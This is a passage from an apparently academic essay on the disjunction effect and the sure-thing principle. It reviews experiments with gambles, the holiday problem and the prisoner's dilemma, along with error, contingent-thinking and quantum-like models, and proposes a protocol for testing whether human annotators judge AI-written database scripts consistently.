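Asking the same person all three questions avoids the problems with shares, but random error can still make a consistent annotator look inconsistent. Someone who always favours Script A but errs independently on 15% of answers will answer A, A and then B with probability

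$$0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 0.11$$

The table compares such annotators with others who really do favour B when the version is unknown and who err just as often.

| Answers (newer, older, unknown) | Always favours A | Favours A, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 61% | 11% |
| AAB | 11% | 61% |
| ABA or BAA | 22% | 4% |
| Any other | 6% | 24% |

Annotators with no preference are even more likely to look inconsistent. Someone who thinks the scripts are equally good and picks at random will answer AAB or BBA a quarter of the time. Broekaert and colleagues therefore argue that one set of answers can't show whether a person breaks the principle. They treat each answer as a random draw that reflects the person's underlying tendency to choose one option or the other.

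Random error can also make a consistent population appear to violate the disjunction law, but only if errors are more common in some conditions than in others. They may be more common when the version is unknown, because the annotator has two cases to consider. In the invented example, the shares of 80%, 75% and 50% would also arise if everyone favoured A but erred 20% of the time on the newer version, erred 25% of the time on the older one, and guessed when the version was unknown. At least 5% of annotators would then give inconsistent answers even though everyone's preferences were consistent.

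Repeating the questions helps to separate error from preference. An annotator who errs with probability $e$ will give different answers to the same question on two occasions with probability

$$d = 2e(1 - e)$$

because one of the two answers must be an error and the other must not. At an error rate of 15%, this happens 25.5% of the time. A researcher who observes $d$ can reverse the calculation:

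$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2d}}{2}$$

Doing this separately for each condition shows whether errors are more common when the version is unknown.

Complete sets of answers are more informative. A consistent annotator with a 15% error rate will answer AAB in both of two rounds only about 1% of the time, compared with 38% for an annotator who really favours B in the unknown case. An error model uses these frequencies to estimate how many people have each set of preferences and how often they err. The estimates assume that preferences stay the same between rounds and that errors are independent. An annotator who clicks B by mistake, remembers the answer and repeats it to be consistent would violate the independence assumption and appear to have a stable preference for B.

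### Noise in tests of expected utility

Economists are having a similar argument about the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais choices. In one example, a person chooses first between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, then between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21 francs. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility should make the same choice both times. But many people take the certain 16 francs in the first pair and the 20% chance of 21 francs in the second.

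Noise could explain some of this. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes the two options harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who favours the safer option by 2 points picks it 88% of the time. After the division, the difference is half a point, and the same person picks the safer option only 62% of the time, even though their preferences haven't changed.

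To get around this problem, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) asked 900 people to value gambles as well as choose between them. A valuation is the prize that would make a person indifferent between two options, such as the certain sum they consider as good as an 80% chance of 21 francs. The valuations showed no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect suggests.

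Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can distort valuations too. They show that average valuations give a biased test under standard kinds of noise unless people are indifferent to risk. They recommend counting an option as preferred if people choose it more than half the time, and counting a violation only if the preferred option changes between the two pairs. By this stricter standard, 41% of 143 earlier experimental designs still show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan's group, the effect and its reverse each occur in 10% of cases.

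The stricter standard also limits how much noise a test can allow for. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices by people whose preferences do violate expected utility. Their test detected the violation in 9,727 of 10,000 simulations, compared with 3 for a test that accepted any result that noise could conceivably produce.

For *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between the lotteries in 18 pairs, 11 times per pair, and recorded how long each choice took. Their method relies on people usually deciding faster when their preference is stronger. It identifies a preference for one lottery if, for every cutoff time, the person chose that lottery within that time at least as often as the other, and more often for some cutoffs. The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and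 the common ratio effect was still frequent. The researchers agree with McGranaghan and her coauthors that earlier data could not rule out noise, but conclude that noise cannot explain the new data.

The bias found in common-ratio experiments should not arise when annotators compare the two scripts. With the utilities used earlier and the same noise in all three conditions, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that an annotator will pick A 95% of the time on the newer version, 98% on the older one and 97% when the version is unknown and each is equally likely. A's lead in expected utility in the unknown case is a weighted average of its leads in the two known cases, so equal noise cannot make an expected-utility maximiser pick A less often in the unknown case than in both known cases. Extra noise in the unknown case could produce that pattern.

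The more-than-half standard is useful for the scripts only if the researcher applies it to repeated answers from one annotator. Applied to a group, it can suggest a violation where there is none. For example, 60% of annotators could favour A for each version and 40% could favour it when the version is unknown, without anyone violating the principle. With those 60% shares, the disjunction law allows any share from 20% upwards when the version is unknown. Response times are also likely to be less informative for scripts than for lotteries, because they would largely reflect how fast an annotator reads code.

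### A protocol for AI outputs

The proposed protocol below would apply the three-condition test to AI outputs, using safeguards from the experiments with gambles. Annotators would see the request for a script, followed by one of three sentences about the database.

| Condition | Sentence after the request |
|---|---|
| Newer version | The shop runs the newer version of the software. |
| Older version | The shop runs the older version of the software. |
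| Unknown version | The shop runs either the newer or the older version, and you do not know which. |

In every condition, annotators would also read the same short note on what each script does on each version. Without it, someone who picks B for the unknown version may not know that B can leave half the records in each table. The note makes the task easier than ordinary annotation, where people have to work out the consequences themselves. Researchers could add a fourth condition with only the original request and the scripts, to see whether annotators choose as they do in the unknown condition. A difference between those two conditions would not be a violation, because the annotators would have different information about the scripts.

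The study would need several pairs of outputs. Four might be test pairs like the two scripts, in which most annotators in a pilot study preferred the same output on both versions. That output should be only modestly better, since even people prone to inconsistency will probably stick with one that is far better. Echenique and Tserenjigmid found something similar for gambles. They simulated a person whose preferences violate expected utility, and the violation showed up in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. In the other pairs, which output is better should depend on the version, so that annotators don't learn to ignore the sentence about the database.

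Each annotator would judge every test pair in all three conditions in each of five rounds, held on different days. That makes 60 judgements per annotator, plus those on the other pairs. A computer would randomise the order separately for each annotator and swap the sides on which the outputs appear. Small changes between rounds, such as different table names, would make earlier answers harder to recall. Because the order is random, researchers could also treat annotators' first judgements of each pair as between-group data. They could then check the disjunction law using judgements that weren't influenced by earlier answers about the same pair.

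Annotators should have four possible answers in every condition: A, B, "equally good" and "it depends on the version". The "equally good" option keeps people without a preference from answering at random and appearing inconsistent. Someone who picks A for each known version but answers "it depends" for the unknown one has not chosen B, though they seem not to have noticed that their choice doesn't depend on the version. Researchers should count "it depends" answers separately and then ask which output the annotator would pick if they had to choose now. Such an answer should count towards a violation only if the annotator then picks B after clearly preferring A for both known versions.

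After the last round, researchers would ask annotators whether giving the shop Script B instead of Script A would change which version it runs. Asking earlier could prompt people to think through the two versions before they choose. The correct answer is no, but an annotator might imagine that a failed script would prompt the shop to upgrade. Picking B in the unknown case could then be reasonable, as with the tax answers that affected whether users checked them. The main analysis should therefore leave out annotators who answer yes. The researchers should also include attention checks, such as a comparison whose text contains a hidden instruction to pick a particular output. In the larger of the two experiments by Broekaert and colleagues, 297 of the 1,119 participants with complete records failed such checks.

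Researchers should decide before collecting data how many B answers make an annotator inconsistent. The table compares three rules for detecting AAB, assuming independent errors on 15% of answers in every condition.

| Rule | Consistent annotators wrongly counted as inconsistent | Inconsistent annotators correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| AAB in a single round | 11% | 61% |
| AAB by majority over five rounds | 3% | 92% |
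| AAB with at least four of five answers in each condition | 0.2% | 58% |

The majority rule is better for estimating how common inconsistency is, and the four-of-five rule is better for showing that it exists. If annotators err on 30% of answers when the version is unknown, the majority rule would wrongly count 15% of consistent annotators as inconsistent, while the four-of-five rule would miscount only 2%. The researchers should therefore use the repeated answers to estimate this error rate before they interpret either count.

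## What experiments with gambles, purchases and games found

In 1992 Tversky and Shafir published three tests of the sure-thing principle that other researchers have since tried to replicate. In the first, people said whether they would repeat a gamble, and in the second, whether they would book a holiday before an exam result arrived. Both tests appeared in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. In the third, people played a game against someone whose move they might not know.

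### Repeating a gamble

Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students whether they would repeat a gamble that could win them $200 or lose them $100. Of the students, 69% would repeat it if they knew they had won, 59% if they knew they had lost, and only 36% if they didn't know the result. Tversky and Shafir called this pattern the disjunction effect.

The unknown case always came last, so the students might have grown tired of gambling by then. But Tversky and Shafir also put one question each to three separate groups of 71 people. Broekaert and colleagues report that 69% chose to gamble again after a win, 57% after a loss and 38% when the result was unknown. Question order cannot explain this drop, because each person answered only one question.

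The totals do not prove that anyone broke the principle. If 69% accept after a win and 59% after a loss, the disjunction law requires at least 28% to accept when the result is unknown, and 36% actually accepted. For the separate groups the minimum is 26%, also well below the observed share.

The evidence that students violated the principle therefore depends on their individual answers. Forty students accepted after both a win and a loss, but 26 of them declined when they did not know the result. Another four declined after both a win and a loss but accepted when they did not know the result. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out that 30 of the 98 students gave answers that violate the principle.

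Some of the 30 may have been consistent people who answered carelessly. But carelessness does not easily explain the drop, because random errors pull every share towards 50%. The two known shares are above 50% and the unknown share is below it, so without errors they would have been further apart. If the students had made errors on 15% of their answers in every condition, the error-free shares would have been 77% and 63% in the known cases and 30% in the unknown case, where the disjunction law would have required at least 40%. That shortfall of 10 points would mean that some students had inconsistent preferences. With only 98 students, however, the shortfall has a standard error of about 12 points.

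The answers also don't show which students were inconsistent. If each student had chosen each answer independently at random, with a 69% chance of accepting after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when the result was unknown, about 26 would have accepted after both a win and a loss but declined when the result was unknown, which is how many did. The numbers giving each of the other seven possible sets of answers also match this prediction to within about one student. Students who like gambling should be more likely than others to accept in all three cases, but the answers show almost no sign of this. The 26 students may therefore have had firm preferences that broke the principle, or all 98 may have shared a tendency to decline when the result was unknown. Tversky and Shafir would have needed to ask the same students the questions again to distinguish these explanations.

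### Attempts to reproduce the gamble result

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner tested four versions of the gamble in *The disjunction effect* (2001) and found no significant disjunction effect in any of them. The first version used separate groups and the original amounts converted to Austrian schillings. The second used separate groups and smaller amounts, and the third had one group answer all three questions. In the fourth, students risked what they believed was their own money, and the researchers cancelled their debts at the end.

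In *The disjunction effect reexamined* (2007), Lambdin and Burdsal objected that Kühberger's group had analysed the wrong people. The principle doesn't determine how someone who would accept only after a win should choose when the result is unknown. They therefore wanted to count only people who would accept after a win and also after a loss, which requires asking the same people all three questions. Lambdin and Burdsal ran such an experiment with 55 people.

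The table compares the three experiments that recorded each person's answers. Its percentages and counts come from the frequencies Broekaert and colleagues list for each set of answers.

| | Tversky and Shafir | Kühberger and colleagues | Lambdin and Burdsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 98 | 35 | 55 |
| Accepted after a win | 69% | 80% | 64% |
| Accepted after a loss | 59% | 37% | 47% |
| Accepted with the result unknown | 36% | 43% | 38% |
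| Minimum under the disjunction law | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| Accepted after both a win and a loss | 40 people | 13 people | 21 people |
| Of these, declined with the result unknown | 26 people | 3 people | 9 people |

All three experiments satisfy the disjunction law. With an error rate of 15%, about two of the 13 people in Kühberger's experiment who accepted after both known results would decline in the unknown case, so the three who did are not evidence of a breach. In Lambdin and Burdsal's experiment, about three of the 21 such people would decline, but nine did. Some of those nine may have meant to accept only after a win and answered the question about a loss by mistake, in which case they could decline in the unknown case without breaking the principle. Broekaert and colleagues criticise Lambdin and Burdsal's method for this reason.

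How the questions were presented may also have mattered. Tversky and Shafir spread them over 17 days, whereas both later experiments showed them together in random order. In the later experiments, people were much more likely to accept in all three cases than if their answers had been unrelated. Ten of Kühberger's 35 participants did, compared with an expected four or five, as did 12 of Lambdin and Burdsal's 55, compared with about six. Seeing the questions side by side may have prompted people to make their answers agree. Tversky and Shafir also reported that people obey the principle once they know what they would prefer given each outcome. Side-by-side questions cannot explain the results of Kühberger's experiments with separate groups, however, because nobody in them saw more than one version.

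Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, tested both problems from the 1992 paper on a much larger sample. They recruited 890 people online and randomly assigned them to answer either one version of each problem or all versions. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when answers are unrelated to the condition and 1 when the condition fully determines them. For the gamble, V was 0.26 in the original experiment with separate groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39) but 0.11 in the replication (−0.07 to 0.20). The results were very similar when the same people answered every version.

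Even a large V would not have proved that people violated the principle. In the two-type population that Gelastopoulos and Le Mens describe, V is 0.5, almost twice the original value, even though everyone obeys the principle.

*New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy, 2017) reports an experiment with a real coin toss and 101 engineering students in Bengaluru. Seventy learned the result of the first toss and 31 did not. The share who wanted to play again was 76.5% after a win, 58.3% after a loss and 54.8% when the result was unknown. The disjunction law requires only that the last share be at least 34.8%, and it was just 3.5 percentage points below the share after a loss. The researchers nevertheless claim a disjunction effect, mainly among women, because a significant majority wanted to play again in the informed group but not in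 the uninformed one. The uninformed group was less than half the size, so a majority there was less likely to be significant. It included only 17 women, seven of whom wanted to play again.

Later work therefore gives little support to the original drop in acceptance when the result was unknown. In the experiments by Broekaert and colleagues, only 5% to 8% of participants accepted after both known results but declined when the result was unknown, even with the original stakes. The figure in 1992 was 27%.

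### Paying to learn an exam result

In the holiday problem, students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap trip to Hawaii. The offer would expire the day before the exam result came out. They could buy the trip, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until after the result. Other students considered the same three options in a version where they already knew that they had passed or failed. These are the percentages usually quoted for the experiment:

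| | Passed | Failed | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Do not buy | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

With groups of equal size, these percentages give a V of 0.21, close to the 0.22 that Ziano and colleagues report for the original.

Most students would have bought the trip after passing, and most would have bought it after failing. Yet when the result was unknown, most paid $5 to wait for it. Someone who would buy the trip either way loses the $5 and gains nothing by waiting.

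Waiting can be sensible for other people, though. A student who would go to Hawaii to celebrate a pass but stay at home to study after a fail should be willing to pay $5 to wait for the result rather than risk buying a trip they would not want. The disjunction law allows for many such students. If 54% buy after a pass and 57% after a fail, as few as 11% might buy in both cases, so the 32% who bought without knowing the result are more than enough to satisfy the law.

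A population in which everyone obeys the principle could produce the whole table. 32% would buy in all three conditions, and 7% would decline in all three. The other 61% would pay to wait when the result was unknown. Some of them (14% of the population) would also pay to wait when they knew the result, and the rest would choose differently after a pass than after a fail. The percentages do not rule this out, though it may seem unlikely that so many students' plans would depend on the result when passing and failing lead to almost the same number of purchases.

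Ziano and colleagues reproduced this result. V was 0.30 in their experiment (0.24 to 0.37), slightly higher than the original 0.22 (0.14 to 0.32), and the version in which the same people answered every question gave very similar results. The increase in paying to wait is therefore well established. To show that people break the principle, researchers need to count how many would buy after either result and still pay to wait. The study's data are public, so other researchers can make that count and check how much of it errors could explain.

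### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $7 if both cooperate and $3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $8 and the other player $2. A player therefore earns a dollar more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates ($8 instead of $7) or defects ($3 instead of $2).

In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), many people defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever move it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. The defection rates usually quoted are 97% against a known defector, 84% against a known cooperator and 63% when the other player's move was unknown.

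The disjunction law requires at least 81% to defect when the move is unknown, but only 63% did, so at least 18% must have answered inconsistently. Chance is unlikely to explain this 18-point gap unless the experiment was very small, because with about 50 independent answers in each condition the gap would be twice its standard error.

Careless answers are also an unlikely explanation. If everyone's preferences were consistent, players would have to choose the wrong move at least 29% of the time in the unknown case to lower the defection rate from 81% to 63%. Only 3% cooperated against a known defector, so they could hardly have made mistakes more than 3% of the time there. Not knowing the other player's move makes the choice harder, but for carelessness to explain the result, it would have to make errors about ten times as common.

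It is less clear that the players who switched were making a mistake. Some may have thought that the other player was probably much like them and would make the same choice, so they took their own cooperation as a sign that both would cooperate. Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle would still rule out switching, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Jeffrey's stricter condition requires the state to be independent of the act, so under it the principle would not apply to these players.

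*Thinking through uncertainty* also treats taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem as a failure to reason case by case. The chooser can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done, but people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, so the comparison with Newcomb's problem does not settle whether cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a mistake.

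A player might also value trusting a stranger. A player who already knows the other's move can reward or punish it but has no need to trust, so cooperating may mean something different when the move is unknown. If so, the dollar payoffs leave out part of what the player cares about. A similar complication is less likely with the two database scripts, because neither offers a chance to trust anyone.

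Later studies of the prisoner's dilemma provide less support than their number suggests. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens list six that followed Shafir and Tversky's, and report that four of them asked the same people about known and unknown moves but analysed only the overall share choosing each option. Those studies typically checked whether an option's share was lower when the move was unknown than in either known case, which can happen even when everyone obeys the sure-thing principle. Their data would need to be reanalysed using each person's answers, or at least the disjunction law.

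### Which findings are secure

The prisoner's dilemma offers the strongest evidence that people choose inconsistently, because a population that follows the principle and rarely errs could not produce the observed shares of choices. The holiday result has replicated best, but its shares alone do not show inconsistency. The gamble result is the least secure of the three, even though researchers have repeated it most directly as a test of the principle. Its evidence of a violation comes from one set of individual answers that later experiments have mostly failed to match.

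In both problems from the 1992 paper, people who did not know the result could avoid committing themselves, by declining the gamble or by paying to wait. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, suggest that people who find a choice hard to resolve may look for further options or keep things as they are. An annotator who has to pick one of two scripts can do neither, which may limit how far the two problems apply to AI outputs. If people depart from the choice they would make under either known result because they want to avoid committing, annotators may be more likely to mark a tie or skip the request than to pick the worse script. An interface that forces a choice would then hide the effect or lead annotators to guess.

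Players in the prisoner's dilemma could not wait before choosing, and they did not know what the other player would choose. The closest parallel for an annotator is a comparison that depends on what the user will do, such as whether the user will check a tax answer before relying on it. Annotators might treat this uncertainty differently from uncertainty about a database version.

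## Why people do not reason case by case

Savage's businessman made his decision by imagining each election result in turn. An annotator who did the same with the two database versions would pick Script A without knowing which version the shop runs. Some explanations of why people fail to do this describe what they think about as they choose, while others are mathematical models of how likely each choice is.

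### Different reasons for the same choice

Tversky and Shafir suggested that people look for a reason to prefer one option. In their gamble, someone who has just won $200 can play again with the winnings, and someone who has just lost $100 can play again to win it back. A person who doesn't know the result doesn't know which reason applies, even though one of them must.

Tversky and Shafir made this precise with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Suppose, for example, that a gain of $x$ dollars is worth $\sqrt{x}$ and a loss of $x$ dollars is worth $-2\sqrt{x}$.

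| First result | Value of stopping | Value of gambling again | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | 14.1 | 15.0 | Gamble |
| Lost $100 | −20.0 | −9.1 | Gamble |
| Unknown | 0 | −2.9 | Stop |

After a win, for example, gambling again leaves the person either $400 or $100 ahead, and these outcomes have an average value of 15. The inconsistency arises in the last row because the person ignores the first gamble and counts from zero. Someone who considered both possible results of the first gamble would see that gambling again is better by 0.9 after a win and by 10.9 after a loss, or 5.9 on average.

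In one of Tversky and Shafir's tests, 87 people saw all three questions on one page, with the unknown case last. According to Broekaert and colleagues, acceptance in the unknown case rose above acceptance in the two known cases. Tversky and Shafir thought that answering the known cases had prompted people to be consistent. But Broekaert's group found a similar rise among people who answered the unknown cases first and so had no earlier answers to prompt them.

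The calculation also fails to predict the effect of larger stakes. Doubling the amounts in the example makes the advantage of gambling again about 1.4 times as large after either known result, so people should become keener to gamble again. In Broekaert's experiment, they became less keen as the stakes rose from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200. This is stronger evidence against the formula than against the general idea that people look for reasons.

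The prisoner's dilemma is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people are inconsistent only when they have different reasons in different states. Defecting earns an extra dollar whatever the other player does, so the obvious reason to defect is the same in both states and the effect should have been weak. Yet that experiment provides the strongest evidence of inconsistency.

### Failures of contingent thinking

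People may also fail to reason case by case because they have trouble imagining themselves in situations that have not happened. In *Cognitive Limitations*, Niederle and Vespa (2023) describe people as failing at contingent thinking when they make a mistake on a problem in its usual form but avoid it when the presentation helps them focus on the states that matter.

In one example, a jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and someone draws a ball at random. The participant and two computers then vote for a colour, and the participant wins a prize if the majority's choice matches the ball. One computer always votes red, while the other always votes for the ball's actual colour. If the ball is red, both computers vote red and the participant's vote makes no difference. The participant's vote matters only if the ball is blue, so the participant should vote blue. Only about 15% do, and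 most of the others seem to vote for the more common colour.

*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) reports experiments with 1,164 people on this vote and four other problems. Each problem includes states in which the participant's choice does not affect the payoff. In the contingent version, participants read what they will receive in those states and then choose for the remaining ones. In the vote, for instance, they read that their vote will count only if the computers disagree, and they decide how to vote in that case. They still don't know whether that case has arisen, and the possible payoffs are the same as in the usual version. Someone whose preference differs between the two versions therefore violates the sure-thing principle.

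An auction shows how different the problems are on the surface. Participants either won a prize worth $5.50 and paid the computer's bid, or lost and received $3. Bidding $5 or more instead of $4 or less changed the result only if the computer had bid $4.50. In that case, winning left the participant with $1 instead of $3, so high bids were a mistake.

The table shows how many people voted for the wrong colour, bid too high, or chose combinations of gambles that expected utility theory rules out. A different group saw each version.

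| Problem | Usual version | Contingent version |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 85% | 46% |
| Ellsberg's urn | 58% | 28% |
| Common ratio gambles | 50% | 25% |
| Auction | 32% | 13% |
| Allais's gambles | 19% | 29% |

The contingent version roughly halved the errors in every problem except Allais's, where the change was not statistically significant. Carelessness cannot explain why 85% voted for the wrong colour in the usual version, because people who guessed would be wrong only half the time. In the contingent version, however, 46% voted for the wrong colour, which is close to the rate expected from guessing, so the new wording may have led some people to abandon a bad rule without finding a better one. The auction is stronger evidence that the wording helped people find a better rule, because 87% of participants bid correctly in the contingent version, although only half of the permitted bids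 were correct.

Another 131 people answered both versions of every problem. The share who changed an answer between versions ranged from 20% in the auction to 73% for Ellsberg's urn. Some of these changes must be noise, since someone with fixed preferences who made errors on 15% of answers would change at least one of the two answers about the urn 44% of the time. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the version affected people's answers. In the vote, 42% of people went from the wrong colour to the right one, and only 4% went the other way. For the urn, 37% became consistent and 13% became inconsistent, so focusing on the relevant states does not make everyone follow Savage's theory.

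Esponda and Vespa also tested which part of the contingent version helps. In a further treatment of the vote and the urn, they pointed out when the choice would matter but did not ask participants to choose for that case. Errors did not fall significantly. This suggests that people need to imagine being in the relevant state, not just know which state it is. Only 71 people took part, though, so the treatment could have missed a moderate improvement.

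Experience with the known cases does not seem to help much either. Niederle and Vespa describe an earlier experiment in which participants saw how the computers had voted before voting themselves. About three-quarters voted correctly when their vote was decisive. When they later voted without seeing the computers' votes, only about 20% voted correctly.

### One uncertain company or two certain ones

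In most of these problems, people have to ignore the states where their choice makes no difference, but with the two database scripts, both states matter. *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa) studies a problem more like the one with the scripts. A company is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120, and a buyer makes an offer without knowing which. The seller is a computer that accepts any offer at least as high as the company's value. The company is worth one and a half times that value to the buyer. The table shows the two offers that matter most.

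| | Company worth 20 | Company worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 20 | Gain 10 | No sale | Gain 5 |
| Offer 120 | Lose 90 | Gain 60 | Lose 15 |

Only about 20% of participants made the best offer for their attitude to risk. In another version, both companies exist and the buyer's single offer goes to each of them. A buyer who offers 120 is then certain to lose 90 on one company and gain 60 on the other. The arithmetic is the same for a buyer who cares only about the average, but the share who made the best offer more than doubled.

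The researchers also paid participants to write advice for future players. Those who made the high offer for the single company tended to mention the possible gain of 60 and ignore the loss of 90. With two companies, most participants mentioned both. Niederle and Vespa conclude that many people can think about two states but find it easier when both are real than when both are hypothetical.

This result shows only that uncertainty can make people overlook a state. It does not violate the sure-thing principle, because the low offer is better for one company and the high offer is better for the other. Overlooking a state would not by itself lead an annotator to pick Script B, because someone who thought about only one version, older or newer, would still pick A. To prefer B, an annotator would have to judge the scripts without imagining either version, perhaps by noticing that B works in batches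 and prints progress messages. In the vote, people seem to rely on the number of balls of each colour in a similar way. Failures of contingent thinking can therefore explain why people miss the case-by-case argument, but a full explanation must also include what they rely on instead.

### Interference between possibilities

Quantum-like models use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe choices, without claiming that the brain is a quantum system. In these models, a person who doesn't know whether they won the first gamble is in a superposition, a combination of the states of mind that go with a win and with a loss. Each state contributes a number called an amplitude to the choice to gamble again. The model squares the sum of the amplitudes to get a probability, which produces an extra term, just as $(a+b)^2$ contains $2ab$ as well as $a^2$ and $b^2$.

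With $G$ for gambling again, $W$ for a win and $L$ for a loss, the formula that Nasu and Maruyama give for this kind of model becomes

$$P(G) = P(W)\,P(G \mid W) + P(L)\,P(G \mid L) + \Delta$$

The interference term $\Delta$ can be written as

$$\Delta = 2\sqrt{P(W)\,P(G \mid W)\,P(L)\,P(G \mid L)}\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two contributions. If they reinforce each other, $\Delta$ is positive. If they partly cancel out, it is negative, and the probability of gambling can fall below both known probabilities. In Tversky and Shafir's gamble, the two known shares average 64% but only 36% accepted in the unknown case. The model can match this with $\Delta$ at −28 percentage points and an angle of about 116 degrees.

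Interference also has a limit, because the probabilities of gambling and stopping must add up to 1. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the probabilities of choosing the other option in the two known states, and $p$ the probability of the first state. When the state is unknown, the probability of choosing that option is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{p\,c_1} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,c_2}\right)^2 \le c_1 + c_2$$

The disjunction law sets the same limit, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma exceeded it by 18 percentage points when the other player's move was unknown. Simple interference therefore cannot reproduce the clearest experimental evidence of inconsistency, and a quantum-like model needs further assumptions to do so.

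### Testing a quantum-like model

Broekaert and colleagues fitted a more elaborate quantum-like model to data from 822 people who passed attention checks. Each person decided whether to repeat gambles of five sizes after a win, after a loss and after an unknown result. They also accepted or declined ten gambles with no earlier round. The researchers used these ten to split people into two groups: 393 who accepted them all and 429 more cautious people who declined at least one.

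The order of the questions mattered among the cautious participants. Those who saw the unknown cases first accepted them more often than the gambles after either known result. Those who saw the known cases first accepted the unknown ones slightly less often than the known ones, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after correcting for tied scores). The less cautious participants showed neither pattern clearly.

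Neither shift came mainly from people who accepted after both known results but declined when the result was unknown, or from people who did the reverse. The researchers found no evidence that participants broke the sure-thing principle itself, so the models had to explain how the shares changed with the order of the questions.

The researchers compared the quantum-like model with two classical ones. In their Markov model, a person always has a definite belief about the first result and a definite inclination to gamble or stop, and both can change at random as the person thinks. Their logistic model takes a weighted average of how attractive the gamble is after a win and after a loss, and turns it into a probability. Each model had nine adjustable parameters. The table shows how badly each model fits, so lower numbers are better.

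| | Quantum-like | Markov | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious participants | 18.96 | 70.96 | 62.15 |
| More cautious participants | 23.23 | 52.77 | 61.00 |
| Total | 42.19 | 123.73 | 123.15 |

The quantum-like model fits much better than the two classical models, with no more parameters. But Broekaert's group also explain that the structure of the classical models keeps the predicted share for the unknown case within the range of the shares for the known cases. The data from cautious participants who saw the unknown cases first fall outside that range, so the classical models were bound to fit them badly. The comparison is good evidence against treating the unknown case as a blend of the two known cases, but it does not rule out classical models without this restriction.

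### Classical models of the same choices

Nasu and Maruyama's model, in which players can have any degree of confidence that the other will defect, is one such alternative. Suppose that 10% of players feel sure the other will cooperate, 10% feel sure the other will defect, and 80% are unsure. If the players who feel sure behave like those who have been told the move, 84% and 97% of them defect. To get the observed rate of 63%, the share of unsure players who defect, $q$, has to satisfy

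$$0.1 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.97 + 0.8\,q = 0.63$$

This gives a $q$ of about 56%. The same method can match any three shares that a quantum-like model produces, as long as none is exactly 0 or 1.

The model does not explain why unsure players defect less. A player who wanted only money would defect at every level of confidence. The puzzle is now about players who feel unsure of the other's move, rather than players who don't know it, but this version is easier to test. Nasu and Maruyama point out that existing experiments have not measured how often people with intermediate expectations defect. Researchers could ask players how likely they think the other is to defect, and then see whether cooperation is concentrated among those who answer near 50%.

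Nasu and Maruyama also discuss two earlier classical models. Xin and colleagues added a measure of subjective uncertainty to a Markov model in 2022. Moreira and Wichert used probabilistic networks with hidden variables in 2018. These networks could match the observed shares but became increasingly complex, and no single simple network covered both the known and unknown cases.

*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) shows more generally that a simple classical model cannot produce order effects like those in Broekaert's experiment if it assumes that answering a question leaves a person's state of mind unchanged. But the paper also proves that a classical model can reproduce essentially any data from a sequence of decisions if answering can change the person's state of mind. For example, deciding whether to gamble after a loss might leave someone warier of the next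 gamble.

Tull and Ozawa argue that ruling out every classical model would require an experiment in which people make two decisions in parallel. Physicists use such tests, based on Bell inequalities, to show that quantum systems behave in ways that no classical model of the same form can match. The gamble and prisoner's dilemma experiments do not have this design, so they cannot show that human choice needs quantum probability.

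It is unclear which psychological explanation is right because the explanations overlap. Someone may lack a reason to gamble because they have not imagined winning and losing separately, and a quantum-like model could describe that person's choices without contradicting either explanation. The explanation based on failures of contingent thinking has the best support, because people's choices changed when Esponda and Vespa changed how a problem was presented. The evidence for choice by reasons comes from experiments that did not measure people's reasons, and the mathematical models mostly show that particular equations can fit particular shares of choices.

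### Predictions for comparisons of AI outputs

The following are untested predictions about annotators who would pick Script A for either database version but B when the version is unknown.

Just listing the two versions would probably not remove the inconsistency. On the contingent-thinking account, an annotator can know that the shop runs one version or the other and still not imagine running the scripts on each. In the quantum-like model, a list leaves both possibilities open, so interference can continue. In Nasu and Maruyama's model, a list leaves annotators unsure, and unsure people are the ones who choose differently. If annotators choose by reasons, a list could help, provided it also gives the consequences. An annotator who sees that A is faster on the newer version and fails cleanly on the older one may notice that both reasons favour A.

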